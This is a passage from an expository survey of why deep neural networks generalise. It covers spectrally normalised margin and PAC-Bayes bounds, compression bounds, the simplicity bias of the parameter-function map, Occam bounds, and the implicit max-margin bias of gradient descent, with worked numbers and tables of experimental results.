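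Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks whose norm product is at most r grows at least in proportion to r. Removing the product from the bound therefore requires information about the network or the data beyond the norms.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues then checked whether the normalised margin behaves as the theory predicts. They trained a version of AlexNet, the convolutional network from the random-label experiment, with plain SGD and no regularisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 categories) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and on versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST with random labels.

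On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz constant rose and fell with the generalisation gap, both during training and between true and random labels, while the length of the weight vector did not. The Lipschitz constant kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised even though the weights continued to grow.

The main result was the comparison of true and random labels on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the raw margins looked similar for both, but after normalisation the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as expected, but with random labels they were slightly smaller on MNIST.

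CIFAR-100 with its true labels, however, had about the same normalised margins as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The paper points to the high test error on CIFAR-100. But a network can learn a good deal about CIFAR-100 and nothing about random labels, and the normalised margin does not reflect this difference. Adding weight decay did not visibly increase the margins. These results come from a single architecture, and later experiments found cases where the ordering of true and random labels reverses.

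Predictions with small margins were also more fragile. Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, and 5.86% of the predictions changed. For images with large margins, the same amount of noise changed 0.04% of predictions.

### PAC-Bayes: adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof of a similar bound using PAC-Bayes theory, which deals with randomised predictors. Before training, one fixes a probability distribution over the weights, called the *prior*, and after training, one adds random noise to the trained weights. The gap for the noisy network is small if the distribution of its weights is close to the prior. If both distributions are Gaussian with variance σ², the distance between them is the sum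 of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so a network that tolerates more noise gets a better bound.

The margin determines how much noise is tolerable. If the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, an example with margin above γ keeps its label. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that noise with spectral norm uᵢ in layer i changes the scores by at most e·B·(s₁·…·s_L)·(u₁/s₁ + … + u_L/s_L), as long as each uᵢ is at most sᵢ/L. Here B is the largest length of an input. The larger the product, the less noise the network can provably tolerate. Their main term is

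√( B² · L² · W · (s₁·…·s_L)² · (sum of stable ranks) / (γ²n) ),

without logarithms. The *stable rank* of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by its squared spectral norm. It is 1 for a matrix that maps every input onto a single line and 512 for a 512 × 512 rotation.

This version avoids covers and replaces bᵢ with more familiar quantities, but it keeps the product and adds a factor of √W. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final form of the 2017 bound is always at least as good as theirs. They also asked when their bound could beat counting parameters. Even if the product is no larger than the margin, this requires stable ranks well below W/L, which is 64 for eight layers of width 512. Random matrices don't meet this condition, so the bound can beat a parameter count only if training gives the weights some structure.

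### Size-independent bounds

The bounds above also depend explicitly on the depth L. With zero references, the correction in R is at least L^(3/2), so the main term is vacuous beyond about 37 layers on 50,000 examples, even if the product of norms and the margin are both 1. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved an earlier bound in 2015 that was worse in this respect, with a factor of 2^L and the product of the layers' *Frobenius norms* (each the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries).

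The factor of 2^L came from peeling off one layer at a time, with each step doubling the Rademacher complexity. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) avoids this factor by applying an exponential function before peeling and taking a logarithm at the end. The doublings then accumulate inside the logarithm, which reduces the factor to √(2·ln 2·L) + 1. For 20 layers, it falls from more than a million to about 6.3.

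They then removed the bound's dependence on depth. If the product of the Frobenius norms stays bounded as the depth grows, and the product of the spectral norms doesn't become tiny, at least one layer must be close to a matrix of rank one. Such a layer passes on roughly one number, so a shallow network followed by a function of one variable can approximate the whole network. The resulting bound contains neither depth nor width, but it shrinks like 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n. For 50,000 examples, the divisor is about 15 instead of 224.

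The bound still contains the product of Frobenius norms, which is often much larger than the product of spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues note that if each layer has a Frobenius norm of only 2, the bound grows like 2^L again. They also proved that spectral norms alone can't give a size-independent bound. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a size-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the others. It builds on a result for linear predictors in which the required number of examples is exponential in the squared ratio of the norm to the desired accuracy.

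### Compressing the network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, addressed the product of layer norms, which arises because norm-based proofs assume that every layer magnifies an error as much as it can. They tested this assumption by training VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and adding Gaussian noise to the input of one layer. The noise was 10% as long as the input, and the relative error fell quickly as the signal passed through the later layers.

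They explain this with the *layer cushion*. For each training example, the length of a layer's output is divided by the product of the layer's Frobenius norm and the length of its input. The cushion is the smallest of these ratios. A large cushion means the layer stretches real inputs much more than random noise. Training increased the cushions considerably, especially in the higher layers, where most of the weights are.

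A network that tolerates noise also tolerates rounding. The compression algorithm replaces each weight matrix with its inner products with a small number of random matrices, drawn before seeing the data. Suppose the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its scores on the training set are within γ of the original network's. Then, with high probability, the compressed network's test error is at most the share of training examples on which the original network has margin below γ, plus a term of order √(q·ln r/n). The number of parameters needed depends on the cushions and the length of the actual score vectors, rather than on the product of norms.

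The effective number of parameters, without constants, logarithms and the factor for depth, varies a great deal between layers:

| Layer of VGG-19 | Actual parameters | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
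| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The higher layers compress to a few percent of their size, while layers 4 and 6 don't compress at all. On the same network, the best earlier norm-based bound corresponded to about 10¹⁵ parameters, far more than the VC dimension. The new bound is far smaller but still vacuous. Even counting layers 4 and 6 at their actual size, these seven layers have about 830,000 effective parameters, and dividing by 50,000 examples and taking the square root gives about 4.

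The bound followed generalisation in some respects. An AlexNet trained on true labels had larger cushions than one trained on random labels. The VGG-19 network's bound and test error both kept improving after its training error had almost reached zero, though the bound improved less than the test error did.

The guarantee covers only the compressed network, because the original might behave differently on new data. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the guarantee to the original network.

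### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, define the *all-layer margin* m of an example as the size of the smallest combined disturbance, applied at all layers at once, that makes the network misclassify it. The disturbance at each layer is measured relative to the length of that layer's input. For a linear classifier with inputs and weights of length 1, m is the ordinary margin.

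If the training error is zero, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors and a small extra term,

test error ≤ (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n × √(average of 1/m² over the training set),

where Cᵢ measures the capacity of layer i alone. The capacities add up instead of multiplying. To see why, replace one layer with a slightly different one. A disturbance that fooled the old network will also fool the new one if you add the difference between the two layers' outputs to it. The all-layer margin therefore changes by at most the size of that difference, whatever the later layers do.

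The bound also depends on an average, so a few examples with small margins loosen it less. If one example in 10,000 has m = 0.01 and the rest have m = 1, the square root is about 1.4, while a bound using the smallest margin would have a factor of 100.

Computing m exactly is hard, but Wei and Ma give a lower bound on it using the ordinary margin, the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs, and the derivatives of later layers with respect to earlier ones. If a network is very sensitive to disturbances on its training examples, m is small and the bound is large. In the worst case, the dependence on depth therefore returns through m, but one can measure the size of this effect for a trained network.

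They also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins, by finding a harmful disturbance for each example and reducing the loss with that disturbance in place. For a wide residual network (WideResNet) on CIFAR-10, this reduced the error on held-out images from 4.15% to 3.42%. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the error fell from 9.43% to 6.72%. Each figure is the lowest error reached during a single run. The experiment is more informative than a correlation because it deliberately changes the margin, but the disturbances might also help for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

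### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses the fact that trained weight matrices often have approximately low *rank*, meaning that their outputs lie close to a space with few dimensions. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, about 20,000 numbers are enough to describe it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) splits each matrix into the few directions it stretches strongly and a remainder with small norm. It counts parameters for the first part and uses a norm-based argument for the second.

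An index p between 0 and 2, which can be chosen for each layer after training, sets the balance. The required number of examples grows with the product of the spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), compared with a power of 2 in the 2017 bound. For a product of 1,024, p = 1 gives a factor of about 100 instead of a million, though the width then appears explicitly. At p = 0 the product disappears, and the bound requires on the order of W·r·L² examples, where r is the rank. With width 1,000, rank 10 and ten layers, this is a million examples, compared with 100 million from counting all the parameters. A million is still 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

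Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, applied the idea to a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. They computed the leading factors of their bound for a published family of small BERT language models. These factors grew more slowly with depth and width than those of an earlier norm-based bound. For every matrix in every model, p = 0 was the best choice, so counting ranks alone worked better than any mixture that included norms. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the complete bounds to be vacuous at these sizes. In a worked example in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a new bound shrinks roughly like e^(−2t) as a parameter t of the example grows, while a spectral-norm bound shrinks like e^(−t). Comparing these upper limits doesn't show how close either is to the actual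 gap.

A different approach does give non-vacuous bounds. In 2017 Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained one for noisy networks on MNIST by using a computer to search for the weight noise that makes a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. Arora and colleagues called this creative but thought that it gave little insight into which properties of a network help it generalise. Margin bounds do identify such properties, but their values are far too large. They could still be useful if they ranked networks correctly and shrank as the training set grew, but some of them grow with more data.

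## Why neural networks favour simple functions

Margin theory compares a network's scores with the size of its weights. The simplicity explanation looks instead at the function that the network computes, and it assumes that real data mostly follow simple patterns. "Simple" has several meanings in this literature:

- A function has a *short description* if a short computer program can compute it. The length of the shortest such program is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so researchers write out the function's outputs as a string and measure how far a compression method shrinks it.
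- A function has *low frequency* if its output changes slowly as the input moves. When you write it as a sum of waves, the slow waves have most of the weight.
- A function is *near-linear* if a polynomial of low degree approximates it well.
- A function uses *few input directions* if its output depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. A linear classifier uses one.
- A network has *low rank* if its weight matrices have approximately low rank.

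These meanings of "simple" can conflict. One example is a function that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd. A one-line program computes it, so its description is short. But changing any one input changes the output, so its frequency is as high as possible, and ordinary networks have trouble learning it.

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how close a network is to linear by fitting a polynomial to its output along the straight line between two data points. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings. Across these networks, the typical degree of the polynomials correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than did the size of the weights or *sharpness*, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Penalising high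 degrees during training improved test results in image and text classification.

Two mechanisms could lead networks to simple functions. The architecture may make most settings of the weights compute simple functions, or gradient descent may learn simple patterns before complex ones.

### Drawing weights at random

Each setting of a network's weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the *parameter-function map* in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They studied it in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, one binary output and about 2,000 weights. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The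 network can express almost all of them.

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew a neural network's weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often the network computed each function. Some functions came up many times, though if all functions were equally likely, the chance of any repeat in ten billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89·r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of possible functions, so the most common one came up in about 1% of draws. If this formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are enough to check only about the first eight.

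The common functions all had short descriptions by a standard compression measure. The probabilities followed a rule from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the largest probability that a function can have.

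The rule follows from a counting argument. If f has probability p, at most 1/p functions can be at least that probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. You can therefore describe f by describing the network and how its weights are drawn, then giving f's position in a list of functions ordered from most to least probable. The position takes at most about log₂(1/p) bits. If the description of the network and how its weights are drawn is short, f has a description not much longer than log₂(1/p) bits, so a function without a short description must be improbable.

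This argument does not show that simple functions are probable, because a map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy the rule. The evidence that simple functions come up so often is experimental. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger case when they drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings put fewer images close to a boundary between the two labels.

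### Making the bias weaker

How fast probability falls with complexity matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are about 2^K functions with a description of K bits. If the probability of each one falls like 2^(−K), every complexity is about equally likely in a random draw. If it falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the 120-bit functions are together about a million times as likely as the 20-bit ones.

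In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this bias to test whether it affects test error. The scale of the random weights barely affects the bias of ReLU networks, so they used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs. As the weights get larger, a deep tanh network enters a *chaotic* regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until similar inputs have unrelated outputs.

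When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the distribution of functions resembled that of a ReLU network, and all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random draws mostly gave complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and picking one of them at random would get half of the test inputs wrong on average. On simple targets, the network with small weights had a much lower test error than the one with large weights. It usually found functions simpler than the target, while the other network usually found more complex ones. Both did badly on very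 complex targets.

Large initial weights could also harm training in other ways, so the difference in test error is not conclusive by itself. A second result is stronger evidence. A function with error rate ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so a function that is wrong 10% of the time fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues calculated this probability for the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the probability that a network has that complexity before training. The products predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for both weight scales and for several targets and training-set sizes.

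The same change had the expected effect on real images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had higher test error when the initial weights were larger or the networks deeper. The researchers could not repeat the prediction on these systems, which were too big. They distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make a working network better. Their results address only the first question, and they expect gradient descent to contribute to the second by learning useful features.

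### Which parts of the architecture matter

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many architectures with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the function's frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility. The three measures agreed closely on these networks, although they can disagree on functions like the odd-number-of-1s example.

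Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Weight size has little effect because multiplying the weights and offsets of a ReLU layer only rescales its output. For tanh, sine and Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections made the functions simple for every type of unit, while multiplying units' outputs together made the functions more complex. Adding units to a layer did not affect complexity.

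Training did not remove these differences. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Dividing by a smaller number makes the label flip more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only in the one with 10. Networks with some other types of unit generalised in all three when the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger when the label flipped more often. Some types of unit failed whatever the constant, so favouring functions as complex as the target is not enough for a network to generalise.

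A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong pattern. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the answer. Networks biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. Those with a moderate bias learned the digit better, and those with a strong bias towards complex functions learned it less well.

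Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simple functions comes from components such as ReLU units, layer normalisation and residual connections, rather than from neural networks in general. They suggest that these components became popular because they suit real data. As a counterexample, they built a network that, with random weights, represented all frequencies equally. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. Their measurements are mostly on small networks with two inputs, though an untrained GPT-2 language model also generated fairly compressible text, and the text's complexity varied with the type of unit in broadly the same way.

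### The Occam bound

A bias towards certain functions gives a guarantee about test error. As in Wilson's square-root bound, let P(h) be the share of a total probability of 1 that function h receives before anyone sees the data. A function with true error rate ε labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − ε. It therefore fits all n training examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Now give each function its own threshold:

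ε(h) = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A function whose true error is above its threshold fits the training set with probability at most e^(−ε(h)·n), which equals P(h)·δ. Adding this up over all functions gives at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with zero training error has

test error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is called the Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The square-root bound comes from a similar argument and also covers functions that make training errors, but it is looser for functions that make none.

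If a b-bit description again has probability 2^(−b), ln(1/P) is 693 for a 1,000-bit description, and 99% confidence adds 4.6. With 10,000 training examples, the bound on test error is 698/10,000, or about 7%, compared with about 19% from the square-root version. For a 10,000-bit description, the first bound rises to about 69%, which is useless with two labels because random guessing is wrong only 50% of the time.

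Mingard and colleagues tested how error grows with the complexity a learner allows. They trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity. For a learner that otherwise picked at random among the functions that fit, test error rose linearly with this limit, as the bound predicts, because its main term is proportional to the number of bits. For the tanh network with small weights, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because training rarely produced complex functions even when they were allowed.

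Like the square-root bound, the Occam bound is vacuous for random labels, because a function that fits 10,000 random two-way labels takes about 10,000 bits to describe. A network can still learn such a function. But if the labels follow a simple rule, simple functions fit them too, and a network with a strong bias towards simplicity is much more likely to learn one of those. P depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for both sets of labels, but training on the true labels finds a function that is far more probable under P.

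### Measuring the probability of real labels

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a related bound to image datasets. They assumed that training picks a function at random from those that fit the training set, in proportion to its probability under random weights. Its expected test error ε then satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where P(U) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training set. To estimate P(U), they treated the network as infinitely wide, because the outputs of such a network under random weights follow a Gaussian process, which is easier to compute with. They used 10,000 training images and reduced each dataset to two labels by putting the first five classes in one group and the rest in the other. The figures are percentages.

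| Dataset | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 7.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bounds rank the datasets correctly and are well below 50% for the first two. The formula implies that the MNIST labels have a probability of about 2^(−2,050) under the convolutional network, compared with about 2^(−10,000) for random labels. The CIFAR-10 labels have a probability of about 2^(−9,550), so the architecture's bias makes them only slightly easier to fit than random ones. As Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the true error. Wilson points to the same fall in probability for a Gaussian process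 and a residual network.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about training. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it with two variants of SGD on the small Boolean network and found close agreement, with some scatter, but said the question needs much more work. Others have tested it by drawing random weights until some fit the data.

### Compression bounds for large networks

You can also compress a trained network and use the size of the compressed file in the bound, instead of taking P from random weights. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, using a standard method for training and compressing networks. They guaranteed an error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing among a thousand classes gives 99.9%. It was the first non-vacuous bound at this scale, though they call it far from tight.

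They estimated that a much better bound would need a network about ten times smaller than theirs (30 KiB, or about 246,000 bits) with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy. With 1.28 million images, the square-root bound would then allow a gap of about 26 points between training and test error. Added to the 10% training error, this would guarantee an error of at most about 36%, compared with a test error of 30%.

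Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks further. They fixed a random starting point and a random set of directions in the space of weights, then trained only the distance to move in each direction, so that a much shorter list of numbers described a network with millions of weights. They rounded these numbers to a few levels learned during training and used fewer bits for the more common levels. Using more directions lowers the training error but lengthens the compressed description, so they chose the number of directions that gave the lowest bound.

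The table gives their guaranteed error rates in percent.

| Dataset | Guessing | P fixed before seeing any data | P based on part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The 16.6% that Wilson quotes for CIFAR-10 is in the last column. Lotfi and colleagues got these figures by training on part of the data, centring P on the result, and using the rest of the data for the bound. They also tested the partly trained network directly on the remaining examples, as one would with a validation set. This test can show that a network works without showing why, yet the simple bound it gave was as good as or better than earlier bounds of the same kind. They conclude that such bounds explain no more than the partly trained network does by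 itself.

The error bound relevant to the explanation is therefore 58.2%. This guarantees much better accuracy than guessing, but networks with error rates below 5% on CIFAR-10 are common. The bound also applies only to the compressed network. Compressibility does change in the expected direction, since the bound gets worse when the pixels of the images are shuffled and better when training starts from a network already trained on another dataset.

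### Wilson's case that deep learning is not mysterious

Wilson argues from these bounds that overparameterisation, fitting noise and double descent need no new theory. Instead of restricting the set of functions, he recommends keeping a very large set and adding a preference for some of its functions, which he calls a *soft inductive bias*. His example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term:

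loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j·w_j², with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial uses only its first terms. If they are pure noise, it uses as many as it needs to fit them. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15 and a penalised one of degree 15, on three problems and a range of dataset sizes. The penalised polynomial was as good as or better than the other two in all cases, so its extra flexibility did no harm.

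A neural network's preference for simple functions has no explicit formula, and Wilson proposes that it gets stronger as the network gets larger. Larger trained networks can often be compressed into less memory than smaller ones, so some compression bounds get tighter as the number of parameters grows. He suggests that adding parameters increases the share of the weight space where the loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect it, and that networks in these flat regions are easier to compress. He still considers it an open question why larger networks have a stronger preference.

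The polynomial shows that the same kind of model can fit noise and also generalise from structured data, without being a neural network. It is less helpful for explaining how well neural networks generalise, because its designer chooses the penalty, whereas a network's preference for simple functions comes from its architecture and training method. Wilson thinks neural networks are distinctive in that they learn their own measure of similarity between inputs, one architecture works across very different kinds of data, and paths of nearly zero training loss connect separately trained networks.

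### Which patterns networks learn first

The other possible source of simplicity is the order in which gradient descent learns. Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained on real data learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. In 2019 Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for nearly all of a network's progress early in training, and that the network's function became more complex later. The same year, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues described a *spectral bias*, in which networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency ones. Theorists have since proved, in restricted settings, that gradient descent can learn a linear function even when the network could fit something more complicated.

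Teney and colleagues object that these experiments cannot separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture, because ReLU networks with random weights already compute low-frequency functions before training. When they started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, a network whose architecture favours simple functions did not end up with a complex one, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the starting point.

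Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for how the amount of training data affects what a network learns. They compare the network to someone who has to send all the training labels to a receiver in as few bits as possible, when the receiver already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model and then corrects its mistakes, so the total cost is

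bits to describe the model + N × (average bits per label, given the model),

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose that a simple model takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits per label, and a complex one takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the simple model costs 1,100 bits in total and the complex one 5,100. With 20,000 examples, they cost 12,500 and 7,000. The complex model becomes cheaper once there are more than 9,000 examples.

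One test of this used handwritten digits that networks had to sort into small and large numbers. The colour of a digit also predicted the label, though less reliably, and so did a pattern of pixels in the last column of the image. The estimate of how many bits a feature takes to describe came from training networks on that feature alone with more and more examples, and adding up the extra loss on new examples until the networks stopped improving. A feature that a network learns from few examples therefore counts as simple.

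For each setting, Marty and colleagues calculated the dataset size at which the model giving the shortest total description of itself and the data changes from using one feature to another. These predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. Networks switched from colour to digit shape after fewer examples when colour was less reliable, and they needed more examples to start using the pixel patterns when there were more patterns to memorise.

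More data did not always improve what the networks learned. With enough examples, they switched from using the shape of the digit to using the pixel patterns, which predict the training labels better but would fail on images with new patterns.

The two correlated measures are less independent than they look, because a feature's complexity is estimated from how fast networks learn it. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when several are available, but not that a measure of simplicity defined without reference to networks would predict this too. The theory also assumes that a model uses only one feature, so it predicts a sudden switch, whereas the trained networks combined features and changed over gradually.

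## When gradient descent finds a large margin and a simple function

Margin bounds and Occam bounds do not explain why training would find a function with large margins or a short description. Gradient descent only lowers the training loss, and in an overparameterised network many settings of the weights give almost no training loss. A training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others, without any explicit penalty, is called its *implicit bias*. For linear classifiers, researchers have worked out exactly which solution gradient descent finds.

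### Linear classifiers

The usual loss for two labels is the *logistic loss*, which is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. Once m is more than a few units, this is almost exactly e^(−m). If a hyperplane through the origin separates the training set, doubling its weight vector doubles every margin and lowers the loss. So no finite weight vector minimises the loss, and gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector forever. The predicted labels depend only on the vector's direction.

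Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to that of the support vector machine. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the SVM's weight vector. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so it matters less and less as ln t grows. The result holds for any starting weights and any small enough step size.

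This happens because the closest examples come to dominate the gradient. Each step adds a multiple of every example to w, with the sign of its label, and the multiple is roughly proportional to e^(−m). Suppose w has length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the hyperplane. Their margins are 10 and 20, so the closer one gets e^10, or about 22,000, times as much weight. When w has length 20, it gets about 485 million times as much. The updates turn the hyperplane away from the closest example until others are equally close. In the limit, w is a sum of positive multiples of the closest examples only, which is the condition that defines the SVM solution.

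The logarithm comes from the same exponential. With a single example at distance 1, each step lengthens w by about e^(−|w|), so |w| grows like ln t and the loss falls like 1/t. The gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the gap.

Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation.

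| Epoch (pass over the training set) | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory explains the rising loss, since a misclassified image has a negative margin, which gets more negative as the weights grow. The table is weaker evidence that a growing margin lowers the error, because most of the fall in validation error came while the network still made training mistakes, and the last 2,000 epochs lowered it by only 0.02 points.

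*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes why finding a large margin would explain generalisation in linear classifiers. When the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions fit the training set, and some of them predict badly. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, so the margin bounds apply to it. The argument still needs data that allow a large margin, which randomly labelled data do not.

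### Deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without offsets are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin in the training set by the length of the whole weight vector, raised to the power L. They show that their main result about how the margin grows also holds when you divide by the product of the lengths of the layers' weight vectors, as the bounds for deep networks do.

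The theorem applies once the average training loss falls below ln 2/n, where n is the number of training examples. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so a network below this threshold classifies every training example correctly. For 50,000 examples the threshold is 0.000014. After 4,000 epochs, the network in the table still had about twice that loss, so the theorem did not yet apply to it, even though its training error had long been zero.

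From that moment on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The proof uses *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and splits each movement of the weights into an outward part and a sideways part. Moving outward multiplies all margins by the same factor, so it leaves the normalised margins unchanged. Moving sideways lowers the loss without lengthening the weights, so it raises the smoothed margin. The normalised margin can't grow without limit, so the sideways movement has to die down. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the direction of the weights then settles on a single limit. This needed a proof because there are smooth functions on which gradient flow spirals forever.

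The limit is a *KKT point* (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem:

minimise |θ|², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example,

where θ is the vector of all the weights. As with the SVM, solving this problem gives the largest normalised margin. At a KKT point, θ is a sum of non-negative multiples of the gradients of the margins, and only examples with a margin of exactly 1 contribute. In other words, any slight change that shortens the weights would, to a first approximation, push some margin below 1. For a linear classifier, only the SVM solution passes this test. For a network, the test is like finding level ground in a landscape, which might be a summit, a lower hilltop or a mountain pass.

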